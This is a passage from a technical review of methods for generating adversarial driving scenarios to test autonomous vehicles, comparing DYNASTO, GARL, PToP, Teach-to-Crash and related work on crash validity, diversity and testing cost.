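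In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a test that would keep such a crash. They replay the adversary's exact movements but replace the tested car's speed control with a model of a careful driver. The crash counts against the tested car if the model avoids it. Their main model follows UN Regulation 157 and waits 0.75 seconds before braking at up to 6 m/s². They checked the results with a Japanese driver model and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

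The table shows the share of each generator's collisions that the careful driver would have avoided. CARS is Xiao and colleagues' own generator.

| Generator | UN model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |

More than 90% of STRIVE's collisions would therefore not count as faults. SafeSim's figure is based on only about 29 collisions, so it is imprecise. The choice of model also affects the result for CARS. The UN model avoided the crash in 88.7% of CARS's collisions, but all three models avoided it in only 73.8%.

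The UN figures are a lower bound on how many crashes were avoidable, because the model can brake but not steer. This matters most at roundabouts, where the model avoided only 57.5% of CARS's collisions. Xiao and colleagues call the generator's objective attribution-aware, but their published formula rewards approaching and hitting the tested car and has no term for responsibility. The high share of avoidable crashes probably comes from how CARS chooses the adversary and generates its movements, and the replay only confirms it.

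Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, apply a simpler test that needs no second simulation. They look at the last two seconds before a collision and call it avoidable if, at any moment, the tested car had either of these:

- at least 5 metres of free space to the side
- a clear distance ahead of more than v²/13 + 1.5 metres, where v is its speed in metres per second

At 25 metres per second, the second condition requires 49.6 metres. The first condition is lenient, since a crash would be classed as avoidable even if an empty lane appeared only a tenth of a second before impact, too late for any car to move over. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault. For the same controller, 39.8% of collisions were classed as avoidable under one policy for the tested car's speed and 80.3% under another.

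In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that RSS distances are too cautious for testing because they exclude many near-crashes that a car could still avoid. Their generator instead uses a physical limit that assumes instant reactions and maximum braking, with an allowance for steering. It looks for situations within this limit in which the tested car still crashes. Training teaches the adversary to increase the danger unless the situation is outside the limit or about to leave it, in which case it teaches the adversary only to return. A penalty averaged over the whole run would instead let the adversary offset a few impossible moments with many harmless ones.

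Ruan and colleagues also retrained a driving policy on the generated scenes and tested it on unseen routes, where its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. This drop shows that most of the test crashes were avoidable, and it is stronger evidence of that than a threshold chosen in advance. But retraining takes extra work, and the remaining crashes may be unavoidable or too hard for that policy to learn to avoid.

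### Aggressive drivers who really exist

A strict validity test can exclude driving that the tested car will meet on real roads. Reimann and colleagues searched drone recordings of German motorways and found 99,656 pairs of vehicles that came closer than the RSS distance. They had set that distance to match the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 90 kilometres per hour, or 25 metres per second, their formula requires about 42 metres. DYNASTO's 10-metre minimum would reject far fewer of these drivers, but it would still reject an adversary that cuts in at 8 metres, which happens in real traffic.

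An unavoidable collision can still be informative because, under ISO 34502, automated vehicles should reduce the harm of accidents they cannot prevent. A car that brakes at once and hits the adversary at 5 metres per second has done better than one that hits it at 20, but a filter that discards both crashes removes the data needed to compare them. Testers could keep invalid crashes in a separate list and compare their impact speeds.

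Right-of-way rules raise a similar problem. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that a car on a priority road may assume that others will obey their stop signs, and that most generators of critical scenarios ignore this limit on what the tested car must handle. The assumption is fair when assigning blame, but it can excuse driving that a human would correct. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the tested vehicle had the right of way in a roundabout, but several crashes happened because it rigidly kept to that right instead of yielding. A filter based only on legal fault would discard these crashes, while a replay with a careful driver would keep those that the driver could have avoided by braking.

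### More than two vehicles

Reimann and colleagues consider two-vehicle situations to be building blocks for most situations with more traffic. But ISO 34502 also includes a case with three vehicles, in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one. Suppose the tested car is following at 25 metres per second when the leader moves aside to reveal a stationary car 40 metres ahead. DYNASTO's formula gives a safe distance of 72.5 metres, made up of the 67.5 metres the tested car needs to stop and a minimum gap of 5 metres. Neither of the other cars has cut in, braked or accelerated from behind, so the crash would count as valid under the three rules, although braking could not have prevented it.

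Dense traffic also makes the tested car's options harder to judge. Hard braking may avoid the adversary but cause a collision with the car behind, and the lane that a driver would otherwise steer into may be occupied. Humeniuk and colleagues limit their rules to two vehicles, and Xiao and colleagues' generator controls one adversary at a time. Ruan and colleagues added 30 and then 50 ordinary vehicles to an intersection, and the collision rate rose only from 89% to 91%. However, only one adversary attacked the tested car, so the experiment did not test how to assign responsibility among several adversaries.

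For tests with 20 moving objects, Liang and colleagues designed the hazard score in *From Particles to Perils* to keep a strict definition of when the tested car is responsible for a collision. But the score combines distance, relative heading and closing speed, and none of these shows who caused the danger. For example, closing speed is the same whether another vehicle drives into the stationary tested car or the tested car drives into a stationary vehicle at the same speed.

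## Highway driving: learn the attack first, then evolve the starting positions

DYNASTO looks for valid failures in two steps. First, an RL adversary learns to cause them from a narrow range of starting conditions, and the program records its actions each time it succeeds. Then a GA varies the starting conditions and replays the recorded actions from each new start. GARL also trains its policy before the GA begins, but that policy keeps choosing actions during the GA's runs instead of replaying recorded ones.

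### Step 1: attacks from similar starts

In step 1, both cars start at 25 metres per second on a two-lane highway, with the adversary 32 to 80 metres ahead. A DQN controls the adversary using the five driving actions described earlier. Humeniuk and colleagues also tried PPO and another RL method, SAC (soft actor-critic), but DQN consistently gave the best results.

The adversary begins with random actions, whose share falls to 5% over the first fifth of training and then stays there. Whenever a run ends in a valid failure, the program stores the starting conditions and the adversary's action at every step. The collection can therefore include crashes that happened by chance early in training as well as attacks typical of the trained policy.

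Similar starts make learning easier because the agent keeps returning to familiar situations. But it never practises against a tested car that starts faster or slower than the agent does.

### Step 2: eleven numbers

The GA describes each start with ten numbers, which give the position, speed, heading, lane and target lane of each car. A car whose target lane differs from its current lane begins the run with a lane change. An eleventh number selects the recorded attack.

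| Setting | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car's position (m) | 247 to 263 | 247 to 304 |
| Adversary's position (m) | 295 to 327 | up to 364 |
| Speed of each car (m/s) | 25 | 20 to 29 |
| Heading of each car (radians) | 0 | −0.08 to 0.08 |

The paper gives the adversary's lowest position in step 2 as 395 metres, which is more than the highest position, so 395 is probably a misprint for 295. If so, the adversary could start anywhere from 9 metres behind the tested car to 117 metres ahead of it.

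The population has 100 members. The program scales all eleven numbers to between 0 and 1, and rounds the lanes and the attack number when it sets up a run. Fitness is the total reward the adversary would have earned in the run. The program discards any candidate that differs from an existing one by less than about 1.5% per number on average.

Crossover and mutation are better suited to positions and speeds than to the attack number, because nearby positions and speeds are similar but attacks with nearby numbers may not be. Each number in a child has a 0.9 chance of a small mutation. With 100 stored attacks, a shift of 3% would replace attack 40 with attack 43, which might open with a different manoeuvre. A child can therefore inherit a promising start but lose the attack that made it promising, unless attacks recorded close together happen to be alike.

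### One attack from three starting gaps

In this invented example, the tested car drives in the right lane at 30 metres per second, and the adversary is ahead in the left lane at 25. Each action lasts one second, speeds change instantly, and both cars are 5 metres long. The recorded attack has seven actions: carry on twice, change lane to the right, slow down to 20 metres per second, and carry on three times. DYNASTO's formula requires a gap of 38.5 metres when the follower is driving at 30 metres per second and the leader at 25.

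| Starting gap | Gap at the lane change | Gap when the adversary slows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 50 m | 45 m | The tested car does not brake and hits the adversary after 7 seconds (valid) |
| 50 m | 40 m | 35 m | The same crash happens after 6 seconds (invalid) |
| 80 m | 70 m | 65 m | The tested car pulls out, then moves back into the adversary's side (valid) |

The first row is the failure recorded in step 1. Starting 10 metres closer leads to the same crash, but the adversary now has 3.5 metres less room than it needs when it slows down, so the crash earns no bonus.

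Starting 20 metres farther back gives the tested car time to move into the left lane. Its training rewarded it for keeping right, so it returns too early, while the adversary is still alongside. This new kind of failure arises because the tested car still reacts to its surroundings. The run lasts longer than the recording of the adversary's seven actions, so the example assumes that the adversary then holds a steady speed.

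If the tested car had stayed in the left lane, it would have passed safely, because a replayed adversary cannot move left to block it as a live one could have.

### What replay costs and saves

Step 2 therefore brings back the weakness of fixed action sequences, although it starts from sequences that have already worked at least once. Replaying recorded human traffic involves a similar tradeoff. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that surrounds a simulated car with real trajectories, lists reproducibility and efficiency as advantages and the other vehicles' inability to react as the limitation. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out that the interaction stops being realistic once the tested car leaves its recorded path. DYNASTO reduces this problem by reapplying its validity rules after every replay.

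In return, the GA needs only one run to score each candidate, and scores stay comparable throughout the search, as they do with GARL's fixed policy.

The trained policy could instead have controlled the adversary live from the new starts, as GARL's policy does, without needing any more runs. Humeniuk and colleagues did not test this variant, so their experiments do not show whether replay is the better choice. Replay likely helps diversity because the recordings include attacks that the policy later stopped using, whereas a live policy would mostly repeat the attack it ended training with. The live policy would also face starts unlike any in its training.

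Another approach is to train the agent on varied starts from the beginning. Earlier methods needed a new search for every set of starting conditions. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead used a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier steps. The network takes the starting conditions as an input, so what it learns from one start can help with similar ones. In a pedestrian-crossing simulation, it solved previously intractable problems. Such an agent can react from any start, but its task is harder to learn than that of DYNASTO's adversary.

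### The two drivers and the budget

Humeniuk and colleagues ran their tests in HighwayEnv, a two-dimensional driving simulator that represents cars as rectangles. They tested two driving programs, both DQNs, from *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024). The first learned to drive alongside one ordinary vehicle and the second alongside four defensive ones. Both earned rewards for driving fast, keeping right and avoiding collisions.

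In the original study, drivers of this kind crashed in about 1% of tests with ordinary traffic. The crash rate was 39% when the car ahead acted at random and 95% when a trained adversary drove it. These figures are weak evidence about valid failures, because Doreste and colleagues started the cars only 0.5 to 2 metres apart. When both cars travel at 25 metres per second, DYNASTO requires a gap of at least 10 metres, so it would reject a crash caused by immediate braking.

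Every method in the DYNASTO study had a budget of 4,000 units, and DYNASTO spent 3,000 on step 1 and 1,000 on step 2. The paper calls these units "steps" in one place and "test executions" in another. They are more likely to be whole runs, because the GA's first generation alone needs 100 runs and a replay buffer for 150,000 steps would be pointless if training lasted only 3,000. If so, step 2 covers ten generations. Humeniuk and colleagues repeated each evaluation at least ten times.

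### Results against other adversaries

They compared DYNASTO with four other adversaries, counting only unique valid failures:

- **Random search** picks every action at random.
- **The GA alone** evolves a fixed sequence of actions before the run.
- **The older RL adversary**, from Doreste and colleagues, chooses its actions during the run, but its reward does not separate valid from invalid crashes.
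- **Validity-aware RL** is DYNASTO's own adversary with the whole budget spent on training.

For both drivers, DYNASTO found the most failures, followed by validity-aware RL and then the GA, which found more than random search or the older RL adversary. DYNASTO's lead over validity-aware RL is 60 to 70% in the abstract, but about 78% for the second driver in the detailed results.

The older adversary did worse than the GA, even though Doreste and colleagues had also tried to discourage unfair crashes. Their adversary earns points for driving fast and keeping right, and the run ends if the tested car overtakes it, which prevents the adversary from hitting that car from behind. But the reward does not depend on how much room the tested car has, and it penalizes lane changes, which discourages the adversary from cutting in.

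### Searching for both at once

Co-evolution is an alternative to working in two steps. The GA generates a starting position, the current policy attacks from it, and the result trains the policy and determines the starting position's fitness. The adversary can then react in every run, and the method needs no recorded attacks. Humeniuk and colleagues tested this design with the same GA, but without the number that selects a recording.

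| Comparison | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| DYNASTO against co-evolution | 11.4% more failures | about 78% more |
| Co-evolution against validity-aware RL | more failures, large effect | no significant difference |
| DYNASTO against DYNASTO with random starts | more failures, large effect | 31% more, medium effect |

Some co-evolution runs found more failures, but the results varied more between runs and depended more on how the search began. The choice between the designs made only a modest difference for the first driver. For the second, co-evolution did no better than RL with the usual starting positions.

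Humeniuk and colleagues attribute DYNASTO's steadier results to optimizing one component at a time. In co-evolution, each half of the search changes the problem the other half is solving.

This makes the GA's scores incomparable, a problem GARL avoids by keeping its policy fixed. If the co-evolving agent also reduces its random actions over the first fifth of the budget, about half of its actions in those 800 runs, or eight generations of 100, would be random. The GA could keep one starting position because of a single lucky swerve and discard another from which the policy would have succeeded 1,000 runs later.

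The agent's training data and targets change even without a GA. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the data shift whenever the agent's policy changes, and that the targets include the agent's own predictions, so an error in one estimate can spread to others. Co-evolution adds another shift by changing where the runs begin. If the GA moves from wide gaps to narrow ones, the network adjusts its weights to fit narrow gaps. The network's estimates for wide gaps can then get worse, because they depend on the same weights.

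Old experience is probably a smaller problem here. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes how stored steps can mislead an agent once its environment has changed. But the tested car does not learn during DYNASTO's search, and the simulator's physics stay the same, so a record of what happened when the adversary braked 40 metres ahead is still accurate even if the GA no longer proposes such starts.

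Co-evolution can work well when neither side learns. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare two versions of the driving system Interfuser. One population contains traffic scenes, and the other contains changes to those scenes that should make the car slow down, such as adding a pedestrian on the crossing or switching to rain. A pair of a scene and a change scores highly if the two versions differ in how badly they break this expectation. Each scene or change gets the score of its highest-scoring pair.

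With 500 simulations per run, the pairs found by co-evolution scored 53% higher on average than those from an ordinary GA and 40% higher than random ones. The ordinary GA found more distinct cases only when Yousefizadeh and colleagues included milder cases and required cases to be very different from one another. A pair's score stays valid in this design because the scene, the change and both versions of the driving system are fixed, whereas scores in DYNASTO's co-evolving variant can go out of date.

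As a compromise, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains an adversary and a driver in turns, over many rounds. It aims to produce a robust driver, and a changing adversary helps by keeping the driver from adapting to a single attack. DYNASTO switches only once, from learning attacks to searching for starting positions. A second round of training from the starting positions the GA found could reveal new attacks, but Humeniuk and colleagues did not try it.

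### About twelve kinds of failure

The clustering described earlier found about 12 clusters of failures per driver for DYNASTO, compared with about 10 for co-evolution and 8 for validity-aware RL.

Humeniuk and colleagues watched recordings from the clusters and describe these patterns:

- The tested car changes lane into a vehicle beside it.
- It does not brake when the car ahead slows down.
- It cuts in too closely, and the car behind runs into it.
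- It copies the adversary's lane change and hits the adversary from the side.
- It moves to avoid the adversary, then changes lane into it. Only the second driver did this.

Most of the patterns involve bad lane changes by the tested car, so the 12 clusters may not be 12 separate faults. At least one pattern was not new, because Doreste and colleagues had already seen collisions in which both cars changed lanes at the same time.

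Like trajectory coverage, the cluster counts favour methods that find many failures. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of failures would show whether DYNASTO's failures are more varied or only more numerous.

### How much the genetic algorithm adds

The version of DYNASTO with random starts helps separate the effect of evolution from that of a wider range of starting positions. For the second driver, DYNASTO found on average about 178 failures for every 100 found by validity-aware RL, and the version with random starts found about 136. Nearly half of the average gain therefore comes from replaying the attacks over the wider range, without evolution. This split is only approximate, because the improvement from random starts was not statistically significant for this driver.

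The same figures suggest why stopping training early helps. If RL finds failures at a steady pace, 75 of its 100 come from the first 3,000 runs, and another 1,000 training runs would add 25. Using those 1,000 runs for replays instead would add about 61 failures with random starts and 103 with the GA.

Part of this gain may come from how the program counts unique failures. To remove near-duplicates, it compares failures partly by the cars' speeds. In step 1, both cars always start at 25 metres per second, but in step 2 their speeds can differ by up to 9 metres per second. Two crashes with the same cause can then count as separate failures.

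Clusters depend less on exact speeds, and the GA produced only about 10% more of them than random starts, or roughly one extra cluster per driver. This difference was not significant. The GA made failures more frequent but did not clearly reveal more kinds of them.

The fitness score may explain this, because every valid failure earns the same 30 points even if the search has already found a similar one. The rest of the score comes from driving too close to the tested car. A crash after 20 steps at half the safe distance scores 40, while one after 3 such steps scores 31.5. The GA therefore favours crashes that follow a long, close approach. Only the removal of near-duplicates discourages repetition, and it compares starting conditions rather than failures.

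Other research has also found that evolutionary search may not cover failures better than random testing. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) tested an automated parking system and a program that reads handwritten digits. It first mapped the failing inputs with a dense grid, then measured how far each one lay from the nearest failure a search had found. NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm, never covered the failing regions better than random testing. Adding a diversity score and replacing part of the population closed about half of the coverage gap, but NSGA-II still did not outperform random testing.

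Their theoretical argument concerns searches that optimize several scores, which converge on a thin front within a larger failing region. The argument does not apply directly to DYNASTO's GA, which optimizes a single score, but this GA also concentrates on the best candidates.

This result is compatible with an older one that seems to contradict it. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that, in tests of Baidu's Apollo, a GA caused twice as many collisions as random testing, and its failing tests were farther apart on average. But average distance can be high when tests gather at opposite ends of a range and leave the middle empty, as in the earlier fog example. A GA can therefore find more failures, spread far apart, and still miss much of the region where failures occur.

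### Two cars on a flat road

Both drivers receive the exact position and velocity of the other car. HighwayEnv has no cameras, rain or glare, so DYNASTO's results cover decisions about speed and lanes, not failures to detect another vehicle. Engineers have doubts about even detailed simulators. In the survey *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about half of the follow-up responses said simulation may not fully capture real conditions such as changing light and sensor noise.

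The simulator also affects which failures are possible. Doreste and colleagues let each driver choose one action per second. If DYNASTO keeps that rate, a driver may need a full second to respond to a manoeuvre, although the validity rules assume a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. With a one-second reaction time, the safe distance at 25 metres per second would be 30 metres instead of 10. Some valid failures may therefore come from the driver's limited chances to act rather than the actions it chooses.

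Cars in this simulator also do not normally drive below 20 metres per second. When Doreste and colleagues retrained their driver against the adversary, it stopped crashing in tests. It had learned to drop to the minimum speed so that it never caught up with the car ahead, a strategy that could fail on a real highway, where the car ahead can stop.

With two vehicles, step 2 searches ten starting values. A third car would add five more, along with its own recorded actions. Those actions would have to fit the timing of both the first adversary's attack and the tested car's response, so a small change in one starting position could more easily spoil the replay. Humeniuk and colleagues leave traffic with more vehicles and simulators such as CARLA to future work.

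## What diversity costs in test effort

The more runs a generator uses on unusual scenes, the fewer it has left to refine scenes that already come close to failure. Several settings in a combined generator control this balance. Training a policy takes additional effort, which published comparisons often leave out.

### Settings that trade failures for variety

Adding a novelty objective makes the search select less strongly for dangerous scenes. In the earlier GARL example, a safe landing stayed on the Pareto front because its settings were unusual. This will happen often. If 20 scenes have unrelated scores on two measures, the first front contains about 3.6 of them on average. Adding a third unrelated measure, such as novelty, raises this to about 7.3, so about twice as many scenes count as equally good. The benefit is that one kind of dangerous scene takes longer to fill the population.

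The loss is greater when the failure score is crude. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang and colleagues gave the GA two objectives: whether the run ended in a violation, and how far the scene was from the rest of its generation. A near miss and an uneventful drive both score 0 for failure. Suppose a generation has ten failing scenes and ten safe ones, and every safe scene is more unusual than every failing one. Each Pareto front then contains one scene of each kind, so half the survivors are safe, and near misses have no advantage over uneventful drives.

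GARL's mutation rule takes no simulator time because it only draws random numbers, but it can replace an inherited setting that worked well with a value from anywhere in the permitted range. A scene with three moving objects has 20 settings. If each setting has a 5% chance of mutating, 36% of scenes pass through unchanged. At 20%, only about 1% do, and a failure that depends on a precise combination of settings will rarely survive. Using more candidates also moves the new value further from the existing ones on average. If the existing fog values are all near zero, the new value averages 0.075 with one candidate, 0.10 with two and 0.136 with ten.

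An entropy bonus reduces the reward an RL agent gets. Suppose the agent can choose between two attacks, with rewards of 10 and 9. With an entropy coefficient β, the best policy picks each attack with a probability proportional to exp(reward/β).

| β | Share of the better attack | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 9.98 |
| 1 | 73% | 9.73 |
| 5 | 55% | 9.55 |

Here the agent gives up little reward for a lot of variety, because the attacks earn almost the same reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten would have the same effect as dividing β by ten, so testers cannot simply copy the 0.005 coefficient that Humeniuk and colleagues chose for RIGAA.

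A DQN explores by taking occasional random actions rather than through an entropy bonus. In DYNASTO, 5% of actions are random for most of training. A random draw from five actions picks the policy's own choice a fifth of the time, so the adversary departs from its policy on 4% of steps. About 80% of 40-step runs therefore contain at least one departure. Some departures spoil an attack that would have worked, and others add a new variant to the collection.

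A duplicate threshold prevents repetition but also limits fine adjustment. RIGAA removes one of any two scenarios whose Jaccard distance is below 0.2. Two ten-segment roads that share nine segments are 0.18 apart, so a parent and a child that differ in one segment cannot both stay in the population. If RIGAA keeps the parent, it can lose a child whose slightly tighter bend would have turned a near miss into a failure. Both roads can stay if they differ in two segments, while 40-row mazes must differ in five rows. DYNASTO allows candidates to be much more alike. A candidate can stay if its starting values differ by about 1.5% of their ranges, which is roughly 0.9 metres for the tested car's position and 0.14 metres per second for its speed.

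Humeniuk and colleagues report only one division of DYNASTO's budget, with three quarters of the runs for learning and the rest for search by replay. For the second driver, the 3,000 learning runs yield about 75 failures and the 1,000 replays about 103, on the earlier scale where 100 is the number RL finds with the whole budget. Moving 100 runs from replay to learning would increase the total only if the extra learning made each remaining replay about 8% more productive. Moving runs the other way would increase the total if it made each replay only slightly less productive. Nobody has measured either effect, so the best division is unknown.

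### How many campaigns repay GARL's training

GARL needs 12 hours of training before it can test anything. Liang and colleagues say that one policy works on all maps, so a tester needs to train it only once. After training, a campaign of 400 runs takes 12 hours with GARL and 11 hours with the GA alone.

On Court, GARL's failure rate of 20.60% gives about 82 failures per campaign, while the GA's 14.25% gives 57. On Lawn, the figures are about 68 and 37. If GARL finds F failures per campaign, its overall rate after n campaigns is

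failures per hour = nF / (12 + 12n)

The GA has no training to repay, so its rate stays at 57/11 on Court and 36.9/11 on Lawn.

| Campaigns | GARL's total hours | Court, failures per hour | Lawn, failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3.43 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 36 | 4.58 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 48 | 5.15 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 60 | 5.49 | 4.56 |
| GA alone, any number | 11 per campaign | 5.18 | 3.36 |

With one campaign on each map, GARL finds 151 failures in 36 hours (4.19 per hour) and the GA finds 94 in 22 hours (4.27 per hour), so their rates are almost equal. GARL overtakes the GA in the second campaign on Lawn and in the fourth on Court, where it falls just short in the third. Over many campaigns, the training time becomes negligible, and GARL's advantage approaches 70% on Lawn and 33% on Court.

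The calculation's main assumption is that testers reuse the policy unchanged. If every campaign needed new training, GARL would stay at 3.43 failures per hour on Court and never catch up. The calculation also assumes that failure rates stay the same across campaigns. Repeating a campaign on the same map and software will mostly find the same faults, so the calculation makes more sense for new maps or software versions. However, the old policy may work less well on those.

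Small changes in the rates also matter. If GARL's failure rate on Court were two percentage points lower, GARL would not overtake the GA until the sixth campaign. An error of that size is plausible because each figure comes from only three repeats.

Keeping the learning task small is essential. GARL's 800 training episodes took about 54 seconds each, or 12 hours in total. The agent with the full range of choices needed 4,200 episodes, which would take about 63 hours at the same pace. Even if that agent were as effective as GARL's, it would not overtake the GA on Court until the 17th campaign.

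Failures per hour is also an incomplete measure, because it counts all failures equally. The GA alone never found a collision with a moving object or a planner crash. For a tester who needs to find those failures, GARL's training may be worth the time in the first campaign.

### What an equal budget has to include

In the 24 hours that GARL needs for its first campaign on Court, it finds 82 failures, while the GA would find about 124 at its average rate. The published comparison gives each method 400 runs and excludes training. RIGAA's two-hour comparisons also exclude training. DYNASTO's experiment is fairer in this respect because every method's budget includes its training.

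*From Particles to Perils* lists six hours for every method, but Liang and colleagues had already trained the RL agents for 1,000 episodes on each map. The tests averaged 54 seconds each, and training episodes of the same length would add 15 hours per map. The adapted GARL had a higher failure rate than the GA alone in only two of the four towns, and by only two or three failures per 400 runs. At those rates, GARL would need about 95 campaigns in Town 7 and 85 in Town 10 to find enough extra failures to make up for the training time.

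Tuning can take more runs than training. Humeniuk and colleagues tried three RL methods before they chose DQN for DYNASTO. If they trained each method only once, for 3,000 runs, the trials took 9,000 runs, more than twice the number allotted to the final experiment. A fair comparison would allow a similar number of runs for tuning the GA's population size and mutation rate.

People also have to build the surrogates that RIGAA and GARL train in, and label the examples used to calibrate DYNASTO's validity rules, duplicate removal and clustering. The methods in DYNASTO's experiment shared these rules, so the comparison between them is still fair, but a company adopting DYNASTO would have to do similar work. A GA could also use a surrogate, for example to reject unpromising scenes before simulation, and should be allowed to when it is compared with a method that has one.

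The result must also be in units that other studies can use. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies and ten earlier surveys and found that the field still lacks standard evaluation metrics. The most informative report would give the number of kinds of failure found after one, five and ten campaigns, and the hours spent, including all preparation.

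### Starting positions that repel each other

Three generators from 2026 use other methods to find diverse failures. The first, PToP, replaced the GA in the Apollo tests described earlier. Its hazard model, a small neural network, uses each vehicle's distance, heading and overlap with the tested car's lane to predict danger. The model learns from near misses and collisions in the tests themselves and updates after every run.

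PToP treats each vehicle as a particle and moves it according to

φ(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ [ τ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) gⱼ + β ∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of particles and gⱼ is the direction in which the predicted danger rises for particle j. The kernel k is 1 for particles in the same place and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term pulls particles towards predicted danger, more strongly at a higher temperature τ. The second term pushes neighbours apart, with a weight β that is separate from the entropy coefficient above.

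Suppose two vehicles are 10 and 12 metres ahead of the tested car, k between them is 0.37, and the predicted danger rises by 0.1 for every metre either vehicle moves closer. With τ and β both at 1, the formula moves the nearer vehicle 0.25 units towards the tested car and the farther one 0.12 units away from it. With τ at 5 and β still at 1, both move closer, by 0.53 and 0.16 units. Liang and colleagues found that a temperature (τ) of 5 made the particles collapse into a single arrangement, with vehicles stacked unrealistically. Using 20 particles instead of 5 also reduced variety in Town 4, lowering the parameter distance from 0.317 to 0.25.

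The particles are vehicles in the same scene, so the repulsion mainly spreads them around the tested car. Variety between scenes depends more on the adaptive random testing that picks each scene. Replacing it with random selection reduced parameter distance in Town 1 from 0.331 to 0.301, about the same as with random starting positions.

Among the three rivals, only PToP's developers compared their method directly with a combination of a GA and RL. The largest gain in violation rate they reported was a relative 27.68% in Town 1, where the adapted GARL reached 18.06% and PToP reached 23.06%. But that version of PToP also replaced the learned policy with KING, which steers the surrounding vehicles by following gradients. When PToP used the same learned policy as GARL, its gain in Town 1 was 16%.

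The results with KING show the GA's effect more clearly, because only the method of choosing starting positions changes. Each cell gives the violation rate, then the share of the map's possible starting points that vehicles near the tested car used in failing runs.

| Map | Random starts | GA | PToP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 21.00% / 25.25% | 20.69% / 25.51% | 23.06% / 31.17% |
| Town 4 | 15.19% / 15.23% | 14.38% / 15.51% | 18.31% / 20.53% |
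| Town 7 | 26.13% / 75.18% | 27.25% / 59.15% | 30.13% / 79.65% |
| Town 10 | 17.13% / 56.31% | 18.51% / 56.49% | 19.81% / 63.54% |

The genetic algorithm barely improved on random starts. Its violation rate averaged 20.2% across the four towns, compared with 19.9% for random starts, and it covered less of the map in Town 7. Its novelty objective also did not increase parameter distance.

However, this GA was a weak baseline. It used only the pass-or-fail score described above, whereas PToP learned from near misses. Its mutation also replaced a scene with a random one instead of adjusting it, which brings the search closer to random testing. The experiment shows that PToP's starting positions are better than this GA's, but a GA with a graded score might narrow the gap.

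### Language models as teacher and student

In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal and colleagues replace evolution with two language models. The student, GPT-5 nano, writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario gives two vehicles a target speed and a position around the tested car for each of six ten-second periods. If the collision rate or the time to collision has not improved over the last ten scenarios and has not reached its target, the teacher, GPT-5 mini, writes a line of guidance for the student's next batch. The prompts include instructions to vary the scenarios, but the program does not measure variety during the search.

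Ghazal and colleagues compared their method with PAFOT, which is a genetic algorithm that uses the same positions, and with ChatScene, which also uses a language model but gets no feedback from the simulator. The results are averages over two speed settings for the tested car.

| Method | Runs ending in a collision | Average time to collision | Input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 90.8% | 18.3 s | 0.55 |
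| PAFOT | 79.1% | 23.7 s | 0.34 |
| ChatScene | 64.0% | 30.3 s | 0.52 |

PAFOT's reported number of collisions per simulated hour is higher, at 179 against 136, but it is inconsistent with PAFOT's other figures. At the lower speed setting, PAFOT's collisions took 25 seconds on average, so an hour would allow only 144 even if every run ended in a collision, yet the reported figure is 197. The share of runs that ended in a collision and the 60-second limit on other runs imply about 91. The same calculation gives 141 for Teach-to-Crash, close to the reported 145. Either one of PAFOT's figures is wrong or time was counted differently for different measures.

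Teach-to-Crash found about 404 "failure clusters" per run, where a cluster is a distinct combination of positions and rounded speeds. There were about 408 collisions per run, so nearly every collision formed its own cluster. The count measures input diversity, so it cannot be compared with DYNASTO's 12 event clusters.

The teacher's contribution is unclear. At the higher speed setting, 90.8% of scenarios with its guidance ended in a collision, compared with 92.6% of those without it. Guided scenarios made up 78% of all scenarios and 77% of all collisions. These figures do not show that the guidance is harmful, because the teacher is used when the search is doing badly.

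Ghazal and colleagues did not include a search that combined a GA with RL, or any search designed for diversity. They also did not report running time or the cost of using the models, so testers cannot tell how many failures Teach-to-Crash finds for a given amount of time or money.

### Keeping a place for each kind of collision

The angle-based search by Javanmardi and colleagues, described earlier, uses niching, which builds failure diversity into the survival rules of a GA. In each generation, the program goes through the scenarios from most to least dangerous. The most dangerous one founds a species, and each later scenario founds another if its collision angles differ enough from those of every existing founder. After crossover and mutation, each founder normally replaces the least dangerous similar scenario in the new generation, provided the founder is more dangerous.

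A rear-end collision can therefore survive even if all the side collisions score higher. This takes up one place in the population per species. Four species take up less than 1% of Javanmardi and colleagues' population of 500, but they would take up a fifth of a population of 20. The similarity threshold controls how many places the program reserves. If both angles differ by the same amount, 17 degrees is enough to start a new species.

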